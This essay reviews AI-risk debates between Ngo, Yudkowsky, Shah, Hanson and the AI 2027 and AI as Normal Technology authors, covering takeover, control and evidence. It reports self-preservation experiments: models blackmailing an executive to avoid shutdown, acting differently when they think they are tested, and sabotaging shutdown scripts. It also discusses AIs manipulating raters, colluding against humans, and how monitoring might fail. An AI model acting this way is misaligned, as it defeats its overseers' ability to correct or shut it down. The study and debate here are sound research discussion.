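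Ngo suggested that training could also limit how long a system stays focused. An AI that had only practised experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky replied that, as he remembered it, the language model Transformer-XL had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) but could handle about 4,000. He wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold extension. Even a tenfold extension would turn an AI that could work for three days into one that could work for a month.

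Ngo proposed a pivotal act in which an AI would make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was among the worst choices, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He would rather use a superintelligence for molecular engineering, which he considered less deadly, though still deadly. Ngo wrote, "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end." He later suggested two more acts. AI could monitor every AI project well enough for the United States and China to work together without fear of cheating, or it could produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders slow development. Yudkowsky answered that governments had never behaved like that, and that persuading them would take superhuman manipulation.

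The argument that only dangerous AI can help depends on a short deadline. If governments could slow AI development by ordinary means, weaker and safer systems might be enough. Ngo objected that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default", but he agreed to work within it. In the first two sessions, he and Yudkowsky mostly set geopolitics aside because both felt better qualified to talk about minds.

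### A planner that never acts

Ngo and Yudkowsky spent longest on an AI that writes plans for people to read and never carries them out. Ngo asked why such an AI would be dangerous, and Yudkowsky asked how it decided which plans to show. If developers reward the AI when people approve a plan, it will learn to search for plans that people approve, and deceiving the reader is one way to get approval.

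Yudkowsky said that it would hardly help if training avoided that problem and the AI simply looked for plans that would work, because the plan would still lead the world to whatever outcome the AI was searching for. If the plan contains DNA sequences for a laboratory to synthesise, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends them itself or a person retypes them into an email.

Ngo then imagined a planner with no aim in the real world. A user gives it a hypothetical situation and a goal, and it describes how someone in that situation could reach the goal. Yudkowsky accepted that this idea was coherent and that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous, though he doubted that ordinary training would produce it. But if someone entered the real world as the hypothetical situation, the same program, unchanged, would produce plans for the real world. Soares pointed out that many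 readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that the difference exists but said a single line of code would remove it.

Ngo wondered whether training could make such an AI spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI designing molecular machines spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, the operators would die. Ngo also suggested limiting the AI to a short outline. Yudkowsky responded with a one-line program that prints a message telling Ngo to save the world, which is safe but doesn't take an AI to write. Yudkowsky thought the danger depended on how much hard thinking a plan requires, because that thinking could be aimed at the wrong outcome.

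Some plans can be detailed enough to be useful and still simple enough for people to check, because some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Mathematical proofs are like this, and a plan for a vaccine or a treaty might partly be. People could use a planner they didn't trust if its best plans were of this kind. Yudkowsky's standard example is not, since no human could check megabytes of instructions for placing atoms. Ngo said he had no particular world-saving plan in mind, so he and Yudkowsky never tested whether one could be both powerful enough and simple enough to check.

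Shah misunderstood this example until November. He thought Yudkowsky meant that any plan capable of building molecular machines would be dangerous, whoever wrote it. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he asked whether a more intelligent human could write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and left the aliens free to correct it. Soares and Yudkowsky both said such a human could, but wouldn't necessarily want to. Shah concluded that the danger comes from a badly motivated planner, which would choose a plan that convinced its readers and still served its own ends. Soares said that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit", and that the problem would be mostly solved if someone had a powerful AI that did nothing but produce corrigible plans for a given goal.

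### How far to trust the abstraction

When they resumed, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a more general objection of Ngo's. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was treating consequentialism the way Yudkowsky had treated recursive self-improvement in the debate with Hanson. He agreed that both ideas are powerful and that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous. But he thought real systems are messier than such ideas suggest, and AI had already become far more capable without improving itself. He expected other factors to matter just as much in the years before any AI became highly consequentialist.

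Yudkowsky admitted that the success of large neural networks had surprised him, but he said his mistake was making a correct argument about the wrong subject. He compared it to a start-up that worries about serving a million users but fails earlier because it can't hire programmers, though its ideas about serving those users may be sound. He still expected an AI that was smart enough and out of control to improve itself explosively, even though AI had reached its present abilities by another route.

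Ngo answered that a forecast also assumes that nothing else will make the argument less relevant. If someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the subject. Yudkowsky accepted that another surprise might come, but objected to counting on one that happened to make AI safe. He put the chance that such a "miracle" would save humanity at less than 10%, mainly because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

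Powerful AI turned out to be easier to build than Yudkowsky had thought, and Ngo is right that this earlier surprise should reduce confidence in any forecast built on one abstraction. But a surprise in that direction is no reason to expect a safer outcome. After hearing the 10% figure, Ngo said he was much less sure how far he and Yudkowsky disagreed about AI minds. He also wanted evidence that Yudkowsky's notion of consequentialism was precise enough to be used for predictions in advance.

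### Shah's account of the disagreement

In November Shah drafted a summary of the debate for the *Alignment Newsletter*, his digest of AI safety research, and sent it to both men. In his version of Yudkowsky's argument, AI will improve until it either destroys the world or performs a pivotal act, and both require plans with an enormous impact. General consequentialist reasoning is the simplest way to produce such plans. Developers select systems for impressive results, but this doesn't determine the systems' goals. Most goals give an AI reasons to survive and gain power, and none of the proposed remedies prevents this.

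Yudkowsky corrected Shah's draft summary. He objected to Shah calling this his "main argument", because he had chosen these points to answer Ngo and would have stressed others with someone else. The draft said catastrophe would follow unless people found a way to constrain an AI's goals. Yudkowsky suggested saying "by default" instead of naming that condition, because there might be other solutions. Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that narrow AI could do better alignment research than people. Yudkowsky called this implausible, and said that anyone who wanted a safely weak system to do work that would save the world was asking for "nonwet water". Ngo also corrected the draft, saying that he hadn't meant only narrow AI and that he thought plenty of people would use even narrow systems to do things that could destroy the world. Shah revised the summary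 before publishing it.

Shah strongly agreed that consequentialist reasoning is dangerous and that developers will build AI that reasons this way. He was still more optimistic, for three reasons. Partial safeguards, such as having an AI state plans without executing them, raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes deadly, perhaps by enough to remove the need for a pivotal act. The AI's goals might be good enough without much special effort. And he expected people to coordinate to avoid some of the worst risks.

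Shah first thought a major crux was whether narrow AI could help with alignment research, and Yudkowsky challenged him to say what it would do. Shah gave three examples. An AI could inspect another network and label its parts in terms people understand, rewrite it as readable computer code, or search for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky replied that ideas like these had always been part of the plan. He said that even if they worked, they would give developers better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it. Shah thought this showed they agreed about what such tools would be but disagreed about how hard alignment was.

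### Why the goal would be wrong

Shah accepted that an AI capable of a pivotal act could also cause a catastrophe, but he thought the most important question was why it would try to. When he asked, people often answered by describing how dangerous a capable AI with a bad goal would be, which he called circular.

In one example from the debates, an AI learns to write replies to emails and social media posts, and users say which replies are good. It is too weak at this stage to harm or fool them. Later, the same AI becomes powerful enough to design molecular machines, a task unlike anything in its training. Yudkowsky said, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail." He expected the AI to remain good at getting results in the new situation but to stop deferring to people. Soares argued that this would happen because every task an AI practises rewards the same simple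 patterns of effective thought, while human values are complicated and only indirectly present in the tasks.

Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure. He argued that an AI that has read much of the internet already understands the concepts people use when they judge its replies, so training might connect its goals to the right concepts. He compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to saying that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, an argument Yudkowsky would reject.

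Yudkowsky answered more fully in February 2022 because he was unhappy that the conversation had stopped with a major question open. He first argued from human evolution. Natural selection selected people only for passing on their genes, yet it produced creatures that build Moon rockets without much thought for how many descendants they will have. When their environment changed, their abilities held up much better than the match between their desires and evolution's criterion.

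His second reason would apply even if training worked perfectly. People make systematic errors when they rate an AI's behaviour, so the most accurate model of their ratings includes those errors. An AI that learned to maximise those ratings, rather than to do what the developers wanted, would discover that it could raise them by manipulating the raters or seizing control of the rating system.

The second argument applies to an AI whose goal is a high rating. Shah hoped the ratings would instead lead to roughly the goal the raters had in mind, and Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew a reliable way to make that happen. The lack of a reliable method is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't show how likely disaster is. Shah made the same complaint about the whole case, saying he could usually agree that people would need to solve each problem to guarantee safety, but not that they would almost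 certainly die if they didn't. Yudkowsky compared AI to rockets, which explode unless engineers get nearly everything right. He thought optimists were behaving like people who plan software projects and expect nothing to go wrong.

### The premises they named

Over about a week, Shah suggested several possible sources of the disagreement, including how useful narrow AI is for alignment research, how hard alignment is, and how much to trust arguments about a mind's internal mechanisms compared with arguments about what its training rewards. He also wondered whether the source was Yudkowsky's warning that people must align a superintelligence correctly on the first try. A fatal failure clearly allows no second attempt, but it is disputed whether practice on weaker systems would teach people most of what they need to know.

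| Participant | A premise he named as important | How it depends on takeoff speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | AI could make a breakthrough in alignment research before it is dangerous | A slower takeoff gives such an AI longer to help |
| Yudkowsky | People can't save the world by doing only less dangerous things with advanced AI | He expected less than five years between roughly human-level AI and AI that could destroy the world |
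| Soares | AI that relies on many shallow patterns won't be enough, and coherent planners will bring new problems | A long period before those planners appear would allow more study and preparation |
| Shah | Experience with AI that people can control will help them align AI that they can't | A fast takeoff would leave little time to study the closest safe examples |

Takeoff speed affects every row but doesn't settle any of them. Shah gave two other reasons why early experience might mislead people. Weak systems might lack the general intelligence that causes the trouble, or they might behave well only because they expect to gain by betraying people later. In either case, a slow takeoff could give developers years of reassuring results that didn't apply to more capable systems. Yudkowsky agreed that early failures teach something. For example, the researchers who met at Dartmouth in the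 1950s, hoping to make great progress on AI in a summer, learned that it was harder than they had thought, but not how to build it.

### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

Yudkowsky doubted that models trained on text would learn to reason like a good human engineer before the world ended. He expected the danger to come from something more like MuZero, DeepMind's program that learns games and plans its moves by search. Language models have since won Olympiad gold and begun to do a good deal of AI research, which favours Ngo's view that training on text can lead to strong reasoning. But developers also train these models by trial and error on long tasks and let them use tools, so the models have less of the passivity that reassured Ngo about GPT-3.

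Because models can now act over many steps, researchers can test whether they resist shutdown. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put sixteen models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left few other ways to avoid the shutdown, so the figure is a poor guide to how often a model would do this in ordinary use. In a version where Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed him in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is.

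In a simpler experiment, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of easy math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 attempts. It still sabotaged the program in 7 of 100 when instructed to allow the shutdown. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) later covered more models and reported sabotage rates of up to 97% under some conditions.

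Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that it was trying to finish the problems, which it took to be its main job, rather than to preserve itself. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, Gemini and the two OpenAI models they tried stopped resisting.

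This result partly supports each side. Yudkowsky argues that a system pursuing almost any goal will treat shutdown as an obstacle, even if it has no instinct for survival. A model that disables a shutdown program to finish its arithmetic is a small example. But he also thinks this tendency is hard to remove, and here a clearer instruction removed it, as Shah would have hoped. The result doesn't settle their disagreement, because both expected that people could correct weak systems in familiar situations. They disagreed about whether the correction would last when the AI became much more capable and faced situations unlike any in its training.

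Yudkowsky suggested a more direct test in November 2021. He hoped that the nonprofit Redwood Research would train a model to recognise and avoid violence, then change the situations enough to reveal what it had learned instead of the intended rule. Researchers could test deference in a similar way by training a model to accept correction in tasks that people can check, then seeing whether it still did so in very different tasks where resisting would help it succeed. If the model repeatedly resisted correction but remained skilled in the new tasks, that would support Yudkowsky. If models remained both deferential and skilled in the new tasks as they became more capable, Shah's optimism would look better founded, though Yudkowsky could still object that the test left out the most dangerous situations.

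## Whether a lead in capability would become control of the world

The fourth claim in the chain is that an AI that resisted correction would go on to gain control of the world, because its superior ability would give it a decisive strategic advantage over everyone who might object.

### Being ahead and being in charge

Hanson's imaginary company UberTool shows that a lead in capability can fall far short of control of the world. If its plan succeeded and it dominated most industries, UberTool would be the most valuable company in history, but a government could still tax it, break it up or cut off its electricity. It would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could defeat all such measures.

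A competitor could also have that advantage without using it. In an early post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected that a mind more powerful than any other might never kill anyone or tell anyone what to do, and Hanson reworded the sentence.

Near the end of the debate, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Hanson imagined a dozen people around a pedestal holding a ring that would make the first person to take it invincible. He said he would grab the ring if he thought they couldn't make a deal and that he would use it better than whoever was about to grab it. He accepted that the others might see this as an act of war and kill him before he reached it.

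An AI project that leads its rivals but is still vulnerable to them does not yet have a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario would be less of a concern if manufacturing were less local and surveillance of technology were stronger. Either would make it harder for a project to gain that advantage before anyone could react.

### Peace among the AIs

Hanson expected many AIs rather than one, so he had to explain why they wouldn't unite against people. On 7 December 2008 he argued that the law would protect humans as a by-product. People evolved to cooperate in small groups through personal bonds, which help little among billions of strangers. Strangers still cooperate because they dislike risk, because their values conflict mainly over resources that fighting would destroy, and because property rights and similar institutions let them enforce deals that benefit both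 sides.

Brain emulations and AIs would need such institutions too. Killing humans would threaten the rules that kept them from fighting one another, and Hanson thought this was the main reason emulations would leave people alone. He also wanted AI developers to show that they could pay for any harm their AIs did, perhaps through insurance, and thought pit bull owners should do the same. Insurers who feared a large claim would test the AIs and slow development where necessary. Insurance is a poor defence against a disaster that would also kill the insurers, but it might prevent smaller ones.

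Two days later Hanson described what people might keep in such a world. He argued that future societies wouldn't enforce a system that gave most of the income to a few "ancients", his term for survivors of earlier eras, just as nobody today would enforce one in which a few companies owned every word and charged for its use. But he thought they would probably enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even a tiny fraction of that wealth would be plenty to live on. If humans kept a thousandth of an economy that had grown 100,000-fold, they would have a hundred times as much as they have now.

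### Writing humans out

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had left out a weak point, which is that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of one another than that all of them together won't race ahead of people. He thought that AIs with no built-in concern for humans would gain a great deal by excluding the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" from their legal system, and that coordinating to do so would be trivial.

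The two men then disagreed about how selfish creatures cooperate. Yudkowsky thought a sense of honour holds the human economy together. Without it, he said, people would have to spend vastly more on policing, as in failed states where the police stop buses to collect bribes. Hanson answered that economists understand perfectly well how selfish creatures can cooperate. He said they might need somewhat more policing, but a global economy would survive.

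Yudkowsky explained that his point about honour concerned selfish beings with human limits on attention. An AI could monitor all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers, so it would have far less trouble with cheats. The point would help Hanson if it applied equally to AIs, since AIs that couldn't trust one another would find it hard to conspire. Hanson had made a similar suggestion, that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove that they were committed to an action. This ability strengthens Yudkowsky's case more than Hanson's, because AIs that can check one another's intentions directly depend less on the inherited courts and property law that protect the humans.

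Hanson argued that it would be hard to exterminate humans and still preserve the institutions that kept the peace. He also asked why an AI that nobody had designed to be friendly would be completely selfish.

Whether the AIs would gain by seizing human property depends on how much doing so would raise the risk of a breakdown of law among themselves. Neither man put numbers on this, but suppose humans own 1% of all wealth, the AIs own the rest, and a breakdown would destroy half of what the AIs have. Purely selfish AIs would then gain from the seizure if it raised the chance of a breakdown by less than about two percentage points. Hanson's argument requires human and AI property to be so closely linked that an attack on one endangers the other, while Yudkowsky's requires only that all the AIs trust that seizures would stop at human property.

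European settlers in North America, for example, drew such a line when they took land from its indigenous peoples but continued to enforce property law among themselves. Someone who agreed with Hanson could answer that the settlers had no reason to expect the same treatment, whereas every AI can expect to become slow and outdated compared with its successors. AIs that planned far ahead might therefore want a rule that protects those who have become obsolete.

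Hanson's account of the ancients makes it harder to rely on such a rule, because he expected future societies to stop enforcing rights that cost them too much. Yudkowsky asked him to explain how a poor majority of AIs would replace a legal system that favoured the ancients, and what they would be thinking as they did it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion against legacies. If AIs can jointly abandon a rule that is expensive to keep, they could presumably also abandon an inexpensive one, so humans would be safe only as long as their property was not worth the trouble of taking.

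### Catastrophe without a single leader

Someone can therefore reject locality, the claim that one system would pull far ahead of all the others, and still expect a catastrophe. For example, the version of Ben who doubts only locality puts the full scenario at 8%. He gives locality a 12% chance, which leaves an 88% chance that many AIs improve together. If he thinks those AIs would have a 50% chance of combining against people and succeeding, and keeps his other estimates the same, this route adds 32 percentage points, raising his probability of a takeover to 40%.

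Locality is therefore a crux for the scenario of one dominant AI, but not for the whole risk. Hanson called it the real sticking point on 7 December. By 9 December he had noticed that Yudkowsky seemed to fear "even nonlocal AI fooms" because of his view of coordination, and Yudkowsky confirmed this. Even if Hanson had convinced Yudkowsky that no project would get far ahead, they would still have disagreed about whether the law would hold.

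They also disagreed about whether a lawful outcome would be good enough. Yudkowsky asked which of the things Hanson valued would survive in a future where almost nobody shared his values. Hanson gave the example of emulations that are only mildly upset by death when many recent copies of them survive, and said this change didn't seem terrible to him. Yudkowsky thought a future run by minds with arbitrary values would contain almost nothing worth having, even if those minds always respected everyone's land.

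### Power outside the machine

The dispute over law assumed that AIs would run most of the economy. In a 2025 essay published two weeks after *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether greater intelligence would bring that kind of power. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they compared AI to electricity, the car and the internet rather than calling it boring or unimportant. They argued that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that AI can become more intelligent without gaining much of it.

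The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answered with a long critique, calling recursive self-improvement "our key point of disagreement". Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the group had mostly talked past them. They thought AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but said their conclusion didn't depend on this. They argued that many of the limits on an AI's power come from the organisations and physical processes it has to work with, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

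Self-improvement is thus a crux for one side but only partly for the other. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. A better candidate for a double crux is whether an extremely capable AI could overcome external limits. The AI Futures Project thinks it could, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Nobody can fully test this until such an AI exists.

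**Adoption.** Kapoor and Narayanan had collected about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and Kapoor and Narayanan gave safety as a major reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had done well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

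The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, determine the speed of adoption. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such figures mix very different uses, and cited a survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

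Hospitals matter little to a takeover, however. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. Kapoor and Narayanan explicitly left military AI out of their essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. That omission is a serious gap in any argument about control of the world, because an army that fears its rival has much less reason than a hospital to wait for better evidence.

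Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought people were already close to the best possible performance at both, because much of the remaining error comes from chance.

The AI Futures Project accepted that abilities such as forecasting have limits but saw no reason to expect those limits at the human level. It argued that someone looking for the limit of forecasting in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, and in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters, whom teams later outperformed. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this supported their own view that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so better AI will also make the people who compete with it more capable.

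That answer works only if people can trust their tools. A team that gets its forecasts from an AI is in a weak position if that AI is the opponent. The prediction about persuasion also doesn't cover other ways an AI could get human help, such as paying for it or offering people something that really was in their interest.

**Human control.** Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They would rely on methods such as auditing, monitoring and limiting each system's access to what it needs. Their example is phishing, where email filters and secure browsers protect people better than trying to build a computer that can't write a dishonest email. In slides on the economic effects of AI, Narayanan predicts that most future work will be specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

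The AI Futures Project considers these methods valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against anything far more capable. It compares ordinary computer security, which is enough against a common criminal, with defence against a foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies secure their computers too, but they also have to make sure their own staff aren't working for the enemy.

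The same critique contains a version of Yudkowsky's argument from 2008. Near the end of the worst branch of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each use an AI to defend against the other. Both AIs have their own goals, and they ignore their assigned roles and make a deal with each other. Adding more AIs for defence helps only if they side with the people they work for rather than with each other. The AI Futures Project concedes that defence might be possible if some of the AIs were aligned, but worries that none would be.

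Kapoor and Narayanan point out that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. The economic argument, that adoption will be slow, is better supported, at least for ordinary businesses. Their confidence that people would keep control depends on how well existing safeguards would work against systems much more capable than any they have faced.

### What the two camps agreed on

Participants in the July 2025 workshop were surprised to find no strong near-term disagreements. One of them, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, then drafted a joint statement and revised it with Kapoor, Narayanan and three *AI 2027* authors (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen). Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement.

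Much of the agreement depends on what the six men call strong AGI. They mean AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate with other AIs at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and cheaper. All six expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They think that when AI automates one part of a job, people will move to another, and some other part of the process will limit overall progress. They agree that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the results would not be normal at all.

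The two sides disagree about how anyone could develop strong AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a company could do so in a laboratory, because they think an AI would have to learn from feedback in the real world, which would limit the pace. The *AI 2027* authors expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and think this will more likely than not lead to strong AGI within a decade. Their median dates were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years later than their medians when they published their scenario.

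The two camps agreed about how much control to give current AI but disagreed about later systems. All six regarded alignment as unsolved and wanted people to treat every AI as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies and government decisions, and thought rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous. In effect, they all want to keep capability separate from control. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can do this by continuing to limit what AI may do, while the *AI 2027* team expects every method except alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

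### Observations that would count

The two camps agree on near-term forecasts, so both expected many of the events that look like evidence. This makes the dispute hard to settle. The table lists the main observations they discussed.

| Observation | How the two camps would treat it | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on the benchmarks in use in 2025 | Both thought this possible by 2027 or 2028 | They disagree about how well benchmark scores predict useful work |
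| AI still makes bizarre mistakes when booking a flight in 2029 | Neither would be very surprised | It says little about AI research, where AI could be much better |
| AI achieves recursive self-improvement | The *AI 2027* authors expect it, and Kapoor and Narayanan say it would make them more likely to be wrong | Limits outside the AI might still hold |
| Developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade | Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would have failed | They doubt that people would necessarily recognise AGI even afterwards |
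| AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting elections | It would contradict a prediction by Kapoor and Narayanan | The human teams may be using AI too |

Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis is about how slowly AI affects society, even if its abilities advance quickly. They therefore told readers who had come to agree with them after a disappointing release of GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough shouldn't count as evidence against the thesis. This is consistent, but it rules out most of the evidence that arrives quickly.

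According to a comment under *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan named one earlier test in an interview, saying he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The close date makes the test useful, but people could argue for a long time about what counts as "fairly general-purpose".

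*AI 2027* includes a timetable against which its scenario can be checked. A post on the blog Second Thoughts cites the *AI 2027* team's estimate that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The post argues that a more important figure is how much AI was speeding up AI research, which the team put at only 17% of what it had predicted for that point. A commenter objected to another part of the post, saying that stories about businesses struggling to use AI should count for little against the extraordinary growth in AI companies' revenue. The 17% figure is evidence against the timetable, but it doesn't rule out a later acceleration. The revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but it doesn't show that they are handing over control.

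Kapoor and Narayanan plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that reports when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for large effects but not always sufficient, so the most informative period would come just afterward. If institutions still changed slowly then, that would support their view that the limits lie outside the AI. In the joint statement, the two camps said they were also developing measures together that would help show in advance which of their two futures was coming.

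## Which kinds of evidence should count

Some participants concluded that they disagreed less about AI than about how to reason when nothing similar has happened before. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%. He traced the gap to the abstractions each of them used and to how far each trusted his own analysis. In 2021, as Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about what a theory must do to earn trust, their moderator, Soares, said they had possibly found a "decently sized meta-crux", meaning a disagreement about which conclusions people may draw from which observations.

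### Abstractions that others have tested

An abstraction, as Hanson used the word, leaves out some details of a thing to emphasise others. A person calculating how hard a hammer hits needs its length and the mass of its head and can ignore its colour, but would need its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. Hanson concluded that no feature is deep or superficial in itself, and that people should choose the abstraction that helps with the task.

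Hanson relied mainly on the economics of growth to think about AI, although he had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. He described his style as applying "standard methods and insights to unusual topics". Thousands of economists had spent decades testing their abstractions on systems whose capacity grows with their knowledge, and he thought a self-improving AI was another such system. No comparable community had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about optimisation. Hanson warned that anyone can invent a theory to explain something distant. He thought that if an astronomer proposed a new kind of matter to fill the empty regions of space, people should ask where they could find or make some nearby.

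His best-known argument from the past relied on a series of jumps in the growth rate: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth was steady between jumps. He argued from their timing that another jump was perhaps overdue and would take a few years at most. He also used the series to forecast that the economy would come to double every week to month.

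Four events are a small sample, and Hanson didn't put great weight on them. He put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. The series also measures total growth, so even a perfect continuation wouldn't settle the question of locality.

### The weak inside view

Forecasters take an inside view when they reason from a causal model of the case at hand, and an outside view when they reason from the record of similar cases. At a meeting in Oxford, Hanson suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky was surprised because it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers. He explained why by dividing problems into three kinds.

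A strong inside view works for problems whose parts people can predict precisely. For example, engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket before launch. Other problems resemble many earlier ones, and people are usually too optimistic about them. The outside view works better there, which means assuming that a project will go about as well as previous ones did, without adjusting for all the reasons why it should go better. In the third kind of problem, the underlying causes have changed. Yudkowsky thought the outside view fails there too, because people only argue about which past cases are similar. He thought they have to use a weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing loose conclusions only where the arguments are lopsided.

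Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law. In 2008 he wouldn't have bet against extending the trend to 2015, since the same kind of engineers would be designing the chips. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it far past the point where $1,000 would buy a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky argued that the designers might no longer be human by then, and that the pace of progress depends partly on how fast the designers think. If minds that ran a million times faster replaced human engineers, progress should speed up. He wouldn't say by how much, or whether growth would still be exponential, but he would be "downright indignant" if progress slowed.

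Yudkowsky is right that a trend gives little guidance once its causes change. But Hanson could accept the modest conclusion that progress should speed up. Predicting a takeover within weeks requires a claim about how much it would speed up, and Yudkowsky said his method couldn't supply numbers.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's series had the same weakness as Kurzweil's line, which is that a past trend may not continue. House prices, for example, rose for years and then fell without any great change in what drives them. He thought Hanson hadn't shown why the four jumps resembled each other or whether their causes were still at work. He said that to use one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there".

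Yudkowsky also argued that people need a causal model to choose a reference class. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry in a toolkit depends on its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thin pin ten feet long has little volume but is very annoying to carry. People know that shape matters too because they can picture the toolkit.

Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have forecast the arrival of human intelligence using abstractions tested only on earlier events. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to forecast it well. Yudkowsky also thought that no earlier trend could have revealed the first molecule that copied itself. But he admitted that he might not have foreseen birds and squirrels either, and might have expected the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop. These cases show that the outside view can miss the largest events, but not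 that a weak inside view would have caught them.

### The complaint about "unvetted" ideas

Yudkowsky agreed that untested abstractions often fail, but complained that this objection ended the discussion. Economists treat a mind as a unit that works, trades and costs a certain amount. His core argument was about what happens when someone redesigns the inside of that unit, and nobody had experience of that. If Hanson rejected every such idea for lack of experience, Yudkowsky said, "it doesn't leave me with much to talk about".

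Yudkowsky also doubted that Hanson applied the rule evenly. Hanson's paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" used a simple growth model to explore how computers that do human work would affect the economy. Yudkowsky compared it with his own model of engineers who run on the chips they design. Nobody had used either kind of model before or observed the world it described, and he guessed that most economists would dismiss both results. He asked readers to ignore the conclusions and consider only how far past experience constrained the mathematics. By that measure, he thought Hanson's model was no better than his own, which was simpler and introduced fewer new quantities.

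Hanson replied that most readers of the blog couldn't judge this, but specialists in growth could. He added that he had given detailed objections to Yudkowsky's model. Yudkowsky had no complaint about those, but he expected the specialists to have "norms that worked for describing humans, full stop".

Yudkowsky and Hanson tried to find a referee. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller, who had written a guest post for the debate. Hanson wasn't sure that Miller had done much research on growth, and proposed his own colleague Garrett Jones, who specialised in intelligence and growth. Yudkowsky was interested but asked whether Jones already had an opinion, and Jones turned out to have read Hanson's paper and liked it. Finding a different economist wouldn't have settled the matter, because the people best qualified by Hanson's standard have the training whose relevance Yudkowsky disputed.

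Yudkowsky had a fair point that although economists may have tested the parts of Hanson's model thoroughly, those tests don't cover its extension to a world where machines do the work. But if both models are untested in that world, it is natural to trust both less. This weakens Yudkowsky's case more, because his forecast was more specific.

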